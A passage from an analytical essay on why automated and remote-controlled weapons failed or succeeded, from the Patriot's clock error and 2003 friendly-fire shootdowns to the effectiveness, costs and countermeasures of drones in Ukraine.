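To follow a Scud, the computer predicted where it would be next and processed radar echoes only from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer had only 24 bits in which to hold it. The stored value was too small by about 0.0000000954 seconds. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the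 error had grown to

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds

GAO listed the effect on the range gate:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres a second. At the slower speed that GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 mph, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. At either speed, the shift after 100 hours is at least four times the shift at which the Patriot lost its target.

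Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that the slow clock became dangerous because programmers had only partly corrected its error. The computer needed the interval between two radar pulses, and if both times had carried nearly the same error, subtracting one from the other would have removed it. Programmers had written a more accurate time conversion, which the program needed in about half a dozen places, but they had not inserted it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

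The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February its Patriot office in Alabama received Israeli recordings in which the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours, and the Patriot could then no longer track a Scud. GAO found that nobody in the office worked this out. Officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running a battery for eight hours at a time, but they corrected the software and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Because the Army had to arrange wartime transport, the new software did not reach Dhahran until 26 February. The Scud had struck the day before, when the battery had been running for over 100 hours.

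Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Doing so twice a day would have kept the error within limits. The designers had expected batteries to move every few hours to avoid detection in a European war, which would have hidden the fault, but in Saudi Arabia they stayed in permanent positions. This was a failure of integration, because the change of role exposed the fault.

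### How many Scuds did the Patriot stop?

Whether a restart would have saved the soldiers depends on how often a working Patriot destroyed a Scud, and estimates differ widely. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) reviewed the dispute for a panel of the American Physical Society in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. About 80 Scuds came down in or near Israel or Saudi Arabia, and Patriots engaged about 44 of them. The Army lowered its success rate twice in little over a year. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found little strong evidence for the Army's claims. The physicist Theodore Postol, relying heavily on 140 television recordings, concluded that the Patriot had destroyed no warheads. GAO examined his method in *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992).

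| Estimate | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Army, March 1991 | 96% success |
| Army, May 1991 | 69% success |
| Army, April 1992 | 59% success |
| GAO, strong evidence of a destroyed warhead | 9% of engagements |
| GAO, weaker evidence | A further 16% |
| Israel's wartime defence minister and chief of staff | At most one Scud over Israel |
| Postol's analysis of news recordings | None |

The difference was partly one of definition, because the Army also counted engagements in which it believed the Patriot had knocked the warhead off course or weakened its explosion. Sullivan and colleagues doubted that a few 50-gram fragments could push a falling warhead far.

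Iraqi engineers had lengthened the Scuds to increase their range, and the missiles tended to break up on the way down, so debris in the sky did not prove that a Patriot had hit one. A Patriot that failed to find its target also blew itself up after a set delay, and on television the explosion looked like a hit.

Better records could have settled much of this. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders because they feared shutting the system down, so they lacked the kind of recordings that had revealed the clock error to the Israelis and had no reliable account of each engagement. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer inspected the ground for about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, when many craters had been filled in. GAO warned that a lack of reported damage could be misleading because some areas had been searched less thoroughly than others.

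Sullivan and colleagues found an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and the recordings, and thought most technical objections to the recordings were weak. The low counts are better supported, because the Israeli investigators and the analysts of the recordings used different evidence and both found very few kills. GAO found any evidence of a kill in only 25 per cent of engagements. If the true rate was near that, a battery with a correct clock would have had about one chance in four of stopping the Scud at Dhahran.

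The Army took the 1991 war as proof that the automatic mode worked. According to Hawley, it then put less experienced people in the crews and cut their training. In 1992 he drafted a paper warning against this but could not persuade the people responsible.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. Its computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew checked for an IFF reply, got none, and fired a missile that killed both airmen instantly.

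The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) identified a long list of contributing factors:

- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado fitted it.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, had probably lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning of some power failures.
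- The battery did not have the codes for Mode 1, a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

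McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that all this left the battery with only Mode 4, which failed, for identifying friendly aircraft.

Early suspicion fell partly on the aircrew. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed a report that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for returning aircraft. The British inquiry found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights, and that the procedures did not account for the Patriots' locations.

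The British inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better, since it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, though the two figures may cover different parts of the decision.

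An accident like this happens only if every safeguard fails. A working transponder would have prevented it, and a crew that waited probably would have too. The test of whether fixing one cause alone would have prevented the accident therefore identifies several causes, and ranking them depends partly on which was easiest to fix.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire.

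On 2 April 2003, according to Hawley's 2017 account, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

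The standby order had created a new hazard, because making a launcher ready now amounted to firing it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, saying he had enough information to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

In other accounts, the operators played a more active part. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study that describes an operator approving the computer's recommendation without checking it independently. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military investigation blamed operators at two batteries. Both versions could be true if the two batteries were in different modes, though neither account reports that they were.

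Postol suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that the false track might have arisen when two similar radars in the same mode followed one aircraft. One radar could have picked up echoes of the other's pulses and placed a "ghost" target where nothing was flying. This explanation fits the official finding of interference, but Postol presented it as an informed guess.

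### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's overall performance in the 2003 war. Over 30 days, nine ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriots were defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, which sounds like an excellent record. But the share of engagements that were mistakes depends on the base rate, meaning how common real targets are among everything the system observes:

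share mistaken = mistaken engagements ÷ (mistaken engagements + real missiles engaged)

= 2 ÷ (2 + 9) = 18%

The Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.2 per cent of engagements. For mistakes to make up 1 per cent of engagements in the actual war, the Army would have had to make no more than about one per 450,000 sorties, 22 times lower than the actual rate.

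Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 per cent interval runs from about one mistake in 5,700 sorties to one in 170,000. Sorties are also a crude measure of the opportunities for error, because about 60 batteries could each observe the same aircraft several times. The Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations, so even a very rare fault was likely to occur.

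Some accounts list three mistakes in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. They probably include a third case of fratricide (mistakenly attacking one's own side). In that case, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar (FlightGlobal, 2004). This was one of Patriot's identification failures, but it shouldn't be counted as a Patriot engagement because only the F-16 fired.

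### The same automation at two tasks

The Patriot did well against ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts. The Board rated the ninth a probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths.

In 2003 the Army claimed that Patriots had intercepted all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) reports that Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information objected that the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches, though that figure includes missiles that didn't threaten defended areas. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) describes a report in which Samson also argued that the targets were slower and easier than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriots failed to stop two low-flying cruise missiles. The Board accepted that the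 ballistic missiles were slow and did not break up, but thought that having to hit them at high altitude, in case they carried chemicals, made the task somewhat harder. Within those limits, the success was real and much better documented than the one claimed in 1991.

Patriot's software guided interceptors to ballistic missiles well, but it was poor at judging whether a track was a missile. The Army had evidence of this weakness before the 2003 war. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in another in April 2002. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown the same misclassifications, but developers had not fully corrected them and trainers had not told crews about them.

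### Would more operator control have cost intercepts?

The Board recommended fixing Mode 4, which was already known to perform poorly in exercises, and giving crews better information about the airspace. It also wanted operators to have more control over firing. Hawley had reached a similar view in 2004, when the general in charge of air-defence training asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

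But Hawley put much more weight on what operators could do. Automation had changed their job from running the system to monitoring it, which humans do badly. Their training consisted largely of what the Army's own inquiry called "rote drills". *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines positive human control as a decision to fire that rests on conscious problem solving, not on accepting whatever the computer recommends. A crew can fail that standard even when it presses the button itself. CSET notes that in at least some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the mistaken engagement. Giving such a crew more authority without better training and information might have changed nothing.

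Hawley has a stake in this explanation because he is defending a warning he gave in 1992, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both criticised the habit of trusting the system. Hawley also blames the one-way development process that Ding blamed for Aegis's displays.

More control would have done more harm in some situations than in others. None of the 11 engagements was against a real anti-radiation missile, so if crews had held fire on every track labeled as one, they would have saved the Tornado and lost no intercepts. Doing so would have put the crews at greater risk, and might look foolish against an enemy who had many such missiles.

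Ballistic missiles leave less time for checks. Hawley thinks their engagements are too fast and complex for a person to control directly, and that an operator who checked everything in a mass attack would be overwhelmed. In 2003 the missiles were few, so a short check by a well-informed crew might have added little risk. But if the delay had let through even one of the nine missiles, and it had carried chemicals or hit a crowded camp, it could have killed far more than three people. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took them out of the fight, since permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at defended areas, so the war offers no direct evidence of whether such a delay would have let one through.

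### What changed afterwards

British commanders recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and changing the Tornado so that any IFF failure set off a cockpit warning. The US Army revised the Patriot's software, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and began teaching crews to question the computer's classification. It also tested a larger command post, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis ship, because two people in a van could not keep track of everything.

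The Army tested these changes in 2006. Hawley, who helped evaluate the test, reported that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their scheduled training but had not reached the required standard, so the test could not fairly show how much the new software and command post had helped. The request to release the software mostly ignored these problems. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that the Army had not made training much longer.

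The firing rules changed. According to Brookings, a later Army manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but says they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. In 2003 the computer had labelled the F/A-18's track a ballistic missile and the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so the manual-only rule would not have covered either aircraft.

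## Comparison with remote-controlled weapons that succeeded

Weapons that succeeded can help test explanations for why others failed. If drifting gyroscopes ruined the Snark, for example, a cruise missile that worked must have drifted less or corrected its drift. Five successes between 1943 and 1991 allow this kind of test, and the war in Ukraine has since provided a much larger one.

### The Mark 24 torpedo

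Engineers began work on the Mark 24, or Fido, in December 1941, and it was sinking German submarines by May 1943. By the US Navy's postwar count, Allied aircraft attacked submarines with it 204 times and sank 37 (18 per cent). American crews sank 31 in 142 attacks (22 per cent). Depth charges sank a submarine in about 9.5 per cent of attacks.

Fido had an unusually easy sensing problem. A submarine that has just dived at speed is often the only loud thing nearby, and the aircrew had identified it before dropping the torpedo. Fido only had to turn towards the louder side. It did not have to identify its target, a task Patriot's computer did badly.

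The American Mark 24 acoustic torpedo ran at only about 12 knots, so a submarine could outrun it on the surface or defeat it by moving slowly and quietly. Few German captains knew this, because the U.S. Navy called the weapon a mine and restricted when crews could drop it. Germany's own acoustic torpedo entered combat in September 1943 and lost the advantage of surprise almost at once. Within weeks, Allied escorts were towing noisemakers to draw it away. Both torpedoes homed on sound, so much of the difference in their success probably came from the enemy's response.

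### Reconnaissance drones over Vietnam

The Lightning Bug flew most of the 3,435 American drone missions of the Vietnam War. The usual count of losses is about 550, or 16 per cent of missions. The drones averaged three and a half missions each, fewer than this loss rate implies, probably because many were still in storage when the war ended. The Air Force could accept such losses because nobody was on board. A pilot facing the same risk would have had about a 17 per cent chance of surviving ten flights, close to the odds that helped to end Germany's guided-bomb attacks on shipping.

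The drones therefore succeeded despite enemy fire and frequent breakdowns. They flew a programmed route past a known place and brought back film, a task that tolerated small errors because a photograph taken slightly off course could still show the target. Their funding was also secure because the National Reconnaissance Office, a secret intelligence agency, paid for much of the programme, and the drones did not have to compete with fighters for that money. After the war they had to compete with fighters for funding, and the Air Force closed its drone units within a few years.

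### From Azon to the laser-guided bomb

Azon, the bomb whose radio receivers the Army reused in Aphrodite, steered only left or right, which suited long, narrow targets. In Burma, American bombers destroyed 27 bridges with fewer than 500 Azons, about one in eight of which hit. Azon was of little use against most other targets, and like Fritz X, it forced the bomber to hold a steady course.

With a laser-guided bomb, an operator shines a laser at the target. The detector in the bomb's nose is divided into quarters, and fins steer the bomb until each quarter receives the same amount of reflected light. The operator no longer has to judge where the bomb is going, and the bomb needs no radio command that an enemy could jam.

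Between February 1972 and February 1973 the US Air Force dropped about 10,500 laser-guided bombs over South-East Asia. About 5,100 (49 per cent) hit their targets directly, and some 4,000 more landed within about 25 feet. The Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam had survived hundreds of sorties since 1965, but in May 1972 fourteen F-4 fighters, most carrying laser-guided bombs, brought it down.

A person still had to find the target, and cloud or smoke could still hide it. The large improvement came from automating only the last seconds of flight, when most of the German guided bombs that responded to their controls had missed.

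### Israel's decoys and drones in 1982

On 9 June 1982 Israel destroyed 17 of 19 Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in about two hours. Its pilots shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft over the following days and lost almost none of their own. Before the attack, small drones had watched the batteries by television. Decoys then imitated attacking aircraft, and the Syrians switched on their radars and fired at the decoys. Crewed aircraft, missiles that home on radar signals, and artillery destroyed most of the batteries.

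The drones provided good sensing, but the result depended on a plan that many units had rehearsed. It also helped that Syrian crews left their batteries in positions Israel already knew. When the US Navy bought Pioneer to repeat Israel's success, it got a similar aircraft without the organisation that Israel had around its drones.

### The Tomahawk

The Tomahawk had the same basic problem as the Snark, an inertial system that drifted, but its designers corrected the drift by terrain matching. A radar altimeter measures the missile's height above the ground and a barometric altimeter measures its height above the sea, so the difference between them gives the elevation of the ground. The computer compares a series of these elevations with a stored map and takes the best match as the missile's position.

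The error then depends on the time since the last fix instead of the length of the whole flight. At the 1970 drift rate of 0.005 degrees an hour, the calculated position moves by about 0.35 miles an hour. If a missile flying at 550 mph gets a fix every 100 miles, the error between fixes grows to only about

0.35 × (100 ÷ 550) = 0.06 miles, or some 330 feet

Near the target, a camera reduced the error further by matching the view below with a stored picture. The Snark had to track stars for ten hours and was still less accurate.

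In the 1991 Gulf War the US Navy launched 288 Tomahawks, and all but six reached cruising flight. Officials first claimed a hit rate of about 85 per cent, but later studies put it considerably lower. The missiles' better sensing worked only because satellites, mapping agencies and mission planners supported it. For terrain matching, mapmakers had to survey the routes in advance. Flat desert offered few features to match, so planners sent many missiles along the same paths, where Iraqi gunners could wait for them.

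### The case against a drone revolution

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues argued that drones are still subject to the old contest between aircraft and air defences. Since the 1960s, radar and missiles have made the air so dangerous that aircraft survive only by hiding from, deceiving or suppressing the defences, while defenders try to find the aircraft without being found themselves. Drones are at a disadvantage in this contest because an enemy can jam their data links. They also need support from jammers, intelligence and trained people, and their targets can hide.

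The study drew three predictions from the popular belief that drones had revolutionised warfare: they should get through air defences, strengthen the weaker side, and make close combat unnecessary. It tested these predictions in three wars that commentators had hailed as proof of the revolution, where they should have held up well. It relied on press reports and open-source assessments, which it checked against one another, but acknowledged that some might be wrong.

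In Libya, the Tripoli government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. Within months, its opponents' Russian-made air defences had stopped almost all flights by its new Turkish drones. In November 2019 Turkey sent anti-aircraft missiles and a powerful jammer to Tripoli. The government could then resume its drone strikes, and the siege of the city ended the next year. The opposing air-defence crews later shot down several more drones by switching off their radars and aiming with cameras, which the jammer could not disrupt.

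In Syria, Russian defences disabled more than 150 drones from 2018 to 2020. Turkish drones did well around Idlib in early 2020, when Turkey was also jamming radars and locating Syrian soldiers through their phones. When the Syrians stopped using phones and sent orders on paper, Turkey quickly lost much of its advantage. Syrian forces shot down ten of the roughly twenty drones Turkey had deployed in a few days that March.

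Drones looked most impressive in the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, where they destroyed around 60 air-defence systems. But Azerbaijan spent more than three times as much on defence as Armenia. It also flew old biplanes by remote control to trick Armenian radar crews into revealing their positions, much as Israel had done in 1982. The decisive battle, for the town of Shusha, took place in fog. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days to reach the town and fought in the streets without drone support.

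Libya is the most persuasive case because Tripoli kept using the same type of drone while the support around it changed, although Turkey also sent fighters and advisers. The argument is weaker where it relies on "skill", since observers tend to judge an army's skill partly by whether it won. It is also narrow in scope. It concerns drones of more than 600 kg, and a companion article, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2022), left out the smallest drones on the grounds that their effects were tactical at most.

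### How much damage do drones do in Ukraine?

The Turkish TB2, a heavy-class drone, performed in Ukraine much as Calcara and colleagues would expect. It destroyed Russian vehicles and air-defence launchers in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but Ukraine largely withdrew it from the front once Russia had organised its defences.

Small drones have succeeded in the war in Ukraine. The most common is the FPV (first-person view) drone, which its operator flies into the target while watching its video feed through goggles. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 per cent of Russian equipment losses to drones. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, attributes 75 to 85 per cent of front-line casualties to them. In September 2026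 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, credited drones with 95 per cent of strikes, according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

Ukraine's defence ministry counts 302,000 Russian casualties from its drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026. The monthly totals in ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) range from about 26,000 to 34,000. Officials say they checked a video of every strike. Video is better evidence than the bomber crews' reports of 1943, but it often can't show how badly someone was hurt, and the ministry has an interest in a high total.

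Reports from the side under attack also suggest that FPV drones are effective. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction* cites a Ukrainian radio expert who said that FPV attacks along the roads caused 70 per cent of the injuries treated at a medical facility near Pokrovsk. The figure covers only one unnamed facility, but Ukraine has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well Russian drones work.

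### Hit rates and the price of a hit

Most FPV drones still miss. Analysts at RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent failed to reach their targets, and that most of those that struck an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, reported that 43 per cent of the unit's sorties hit their targets. The share fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included sorties the crew had to call off.

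Dividing the number of drones used by the number of casualties gives a rougher check. Molloy reports that Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, and the ministry's 2026 count averages about 31,000 casualties a month. If drone use has not fallen, Ukraine uses at least six or seven drones for every casualty. This isn't a hit rate, because many drones attack vehicles and one hit can wound several people.

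Long-range drones do worse against good defences. dev.ua's *Russian air defense misses approximately 10% of strike drones* summarises another RUSI study, in which Ukrainian officers said that about 10 of every 100 to 150 drones they launch at a well-protected target reach it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that 17 per cent of the long-range drones Russia launched that month hit something, or 28 per cent excluding decoys.

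What matters to the buyer is the average cost of a success:

cost per hit = price of one drone ÷ share of drones that hit

| Weapon | Price of one | Share that arrive or hit | Cost per arrival or hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPV drone, at the better RUSI rate | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
| FPV drone, at the worse RUSI rate | $500 | 20% | $2,500 |
| Russian Shahed-type drone, December 2025 | $35,000 | 28% | $124,000 |
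| Ukrainian long-range drone, low estimate | $20,000 | 10 in 100 | $200,000 |
| Ukrainian long-range drone, high estimate | $80,000 | 10 in 150 | $1.2 million |

The FPV price is a commonly quoted figure, and the Shahed figure leaves out the cost of decoys. Even $2,500 is little to pay for a hit on a truck or a gun. A long-range strike makes sense against a refinery but not a truck. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* explains that Ukraine often picks sites where a few drones can start a larger fire.

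Germany's guided bombs show how much the losses from each attempt matter. By Bollinger's counts, the Luftwaffe lost at least 2.6 bombers, with their crews, for each hit. An FPV crew can miss four times and try again from cover. But operators are still at risk. Molloy calls them the enemy's first target, and the table does not include the cost of replacing a trained one.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of at least one hit. If each of ten drones has a 20 per cent chance and they fail independently, the chance that at least one hits is

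1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

A jammer breaks the assumption of independence, because it can bring down all ten for the same reason.

Using these weapons cheaply and in large numbers therefore depends on production. According to Molloy, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, while more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Horowitz and colleagues put the 2025 output of all robotic systems at about four million, so the exact number is uncertain, but both figures are hundreds of times the 2022 output. By comparison, the US Navy had planned only a few hundred TDR-1s, and Replicator aimed for thousands of systems.

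### Jamming and the return of the cable

The highest published figure for jamming losses comes from a Russian anti-drone unit, which has a stake in the result. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks* repeats the unit's claim that 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs around Bakhmut failed to reach their targets. The unit mainly credited its own jamming, though hills and distance also blocked the radio signal. RUSI's figure of 60 to 80 per cent covers failures of every kind, so the share due to jamming alone must be lower. That share probably varies a good deal from place to place.

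Both sides changed frequencies to avoid jamming. In 2023 most FPVs used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, Molloy reports, they were spread between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and neither army had enough jammers to cover the whole range. German engineers in 1943 apparently never left their original band, which made their weapons much easier for the Allies to jam.

The other solution was to control the drone by cable. A Ukrainian radio expert, Serhiy Beskrestnov, first documented a Russian drone trailing optical fibre on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainian engineers copied it within about a week. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built one in 2022, when a spool with 500 metres of fibre cost $1,000. The design became practical only when fibre got cheaper. By January 2026 the usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres, and some drones have since flown 40 to 50 kilometres.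 Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that fibre-guided drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

A fibre drone flies over most of the obstacles that stopped the Goliath, but its cable causes other problems. The spool is heavy and leaves less room for explosive. Fibre catches on trees, so operators in the woods of Russia's Kursk region had to fly slowly, and soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. Around Pokrovsk, so much loose fibre covered the ground that it wrapped around vehicles' wheels and tracks.

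### Onboard tracking and ground robots

A drone that can follow a target by itself needs no link to its operator in the last seconds of flight. Horowitz and colleagues describe the TFL-1, a Ukrainian system that continues to the target an operator has chosen even if jamming cuts the connection. As with the laser-guided bomb, a person finds the target and a machine handles the final approach. The American-designed Hornet does something similar at ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026.

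Some drones now select targets too. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview with an executive of a company that makes drone guidance, a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, and an analysis of the wreckage showed that it had picked its own target. Wreckage is stronger evidence than a company's sales claims, but it shows only that the drone could choose a target, not how well. An operator who hunts Russian drones told Molloy that every producer was working on fully autonomous interceptors and none had succeeded yet.

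Ground robots have spread more recently. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked a position near Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that by February 2026 machines were holding more and more of the front line. Their operators can watch from a drone overhead, which avoids the need for a direct view that made the Goliath so awkward. But there are few figures on how often ground robots finish their missions, so their success is much harder to judge than that of FPVs.

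Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems and gave drone operators their own military trade, whereas DASH never got its permanent training staff. The Ukrainian branch has 2.5 per cent of the armed forces' personnel and accounts for 35 per cent of the targets they hit, according to *Сили безпілотних систем*, a report by Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service. By its own count, the branch killed or wounded 2,699 Russian infantry in the first five days of October 2026 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*).

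### Weapons that disappointed in Ukraine

The TB2 was one of several weapons that became less effective after early success. Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite signals, hit about 70 per cent of its targets when Ukraine first used it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the rate had fallen to 6 per cent within weeks, as Russian forces learned to jam the signals. The shell's quality had not dropped, so its decline is one of the clearest examples of a countermeasure defeating a weapon.

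A weapon's success rate can also fall and then partly recover. The success rate of the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main long-range drones, fell steeply over a long period before its maker saw signs of recovery, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. Any hit rate cited from Ukraine should therefore include its date.

### Do drones now decide wars?

Some observers think remote-controlled weapons have succeeded in Ukraine. Tucker (2026) makes the boldest claim in the title of a video for the news site Defense One, *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*. Horowitz and colleagues are more careful. They credit the growth of drone operations with much of Ukraine's success in retaking 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, after a year of Russian gains, but expect that Russia's refusal to negotiate may keep the war going anyway.

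The evidence is mixed for the first of the three predictions, that drones get through defences. In May 2026 Ukraine was stopping 92 per cent of Russia's Shahed-type drones, many of them with interceptor drones that cost $1,000 to $5,000. Yet by the estimates Molloy gives, enough Ukrainian drones got through to put between a third and two-fifths of Russia's oil refining capacity out of action. At the front, drones have mostly helped the defender, because advancing soldiers and vehicles have to come into view.

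Ukraine has built drones at home quickly and cheaply enough to offset its inferiority, which Calcara and colleagues found no weaker side doing in the three wars they studied. But Russia also has large numbers of drones, and Ukraine receives foreign money, parts and intelligence. The war shows that drones can help a weaker country survive, but not that they make it equal to a stronger one.

Close combat has not disappeared. Molloy accepts the army's adage that a drone cannot hold ground. In November 2025 a Russian column assaulted Pokrovsk under dense fog that had grounded reconnaissance for days. Fog had also helped decide the battle of Shusha five years earlier.

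The sceptics were right that forces hide, jam and shoot back, and that drones need a lot of support, but they were wrong to set small drones aside. A single FPV attack is a tactical event, but some 30,000 casualties a month affect the whole war. Stephen Biddle, whose work on land warfare inspired the 2022 study, argued in 2023 that Ukraine showed evolution instead of revolution, because armies still survived by dispersing and taking cover. They still do, but he wrote before most of the growth in drone numbers. Jajcay's more practical objection is that most of the targets his unit hit had already been struck by another weapon or could have been dealt with more cheaply by a mortar. If that is common, drones' share of casualties overstates how much less effective an army would be without them.

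### Failures and successes side by side

In the table, "main" and "part" describe how much a cause contributed to a failure. For successes, "solved" means the users overcame the problem, "avoided" means it hardly arose, and "present" means the weapon succeeded in spite of it. A question mark means the judgement is doubtful, and a dash means there is little evidence either way. The rows for Aegis and Patriot cover only their attacks on the wrong aircraft.

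| Case | Sensing | Integration | Doctrine | Countermeasures | Unreliability | Better alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Failures** | | | | | | |
| Kettering Bug | part? | part | – | – | main | – |
| Goliath | part | – | part? | main | part | – |
| TDR-1 | part? | part | part? | part | part | main |
| Fritz X and Hs 293 | part | – | – | main | part? | – |
| V-1 | part | part | part? | main | part | – |
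| Snark | main | part? | part? | – | part | part |
| DASH | – | main | part | – | part | part? |
| Aquila | main? | main | – | – | part | – |
| Aegis, 1988 | part | main | part | – | – | – |
| Patriot, 2003 | main | main? | part | – | part | – |
| **Successes** | | | | | | |
| Mark 24 torpedo | solved | solved | solved | avoided | solved? | avoided |
| Lightning Bug | avoided | solved | solved | present | present | avoided |
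| Laser-guided bomb, 1972 | solved | solved | solved | present | solved? | avoided |
| Israel, 1982 | solved | solved | solved | solved | – | avoided? |
| Tomahawk, 1991 | solved | solved | solved | present? | solved | avoided |
| Small drones in Ukraine | solved? | solved | solved | present | present | avoided? |

Several entries could reasonably be classified differently. German planners accepted the V-1's inaccuracy, so that inaccuracy belongs partly under doctrine as well as sensing. The poor video from Aquila's secure data link belongs under both sensing and integration.

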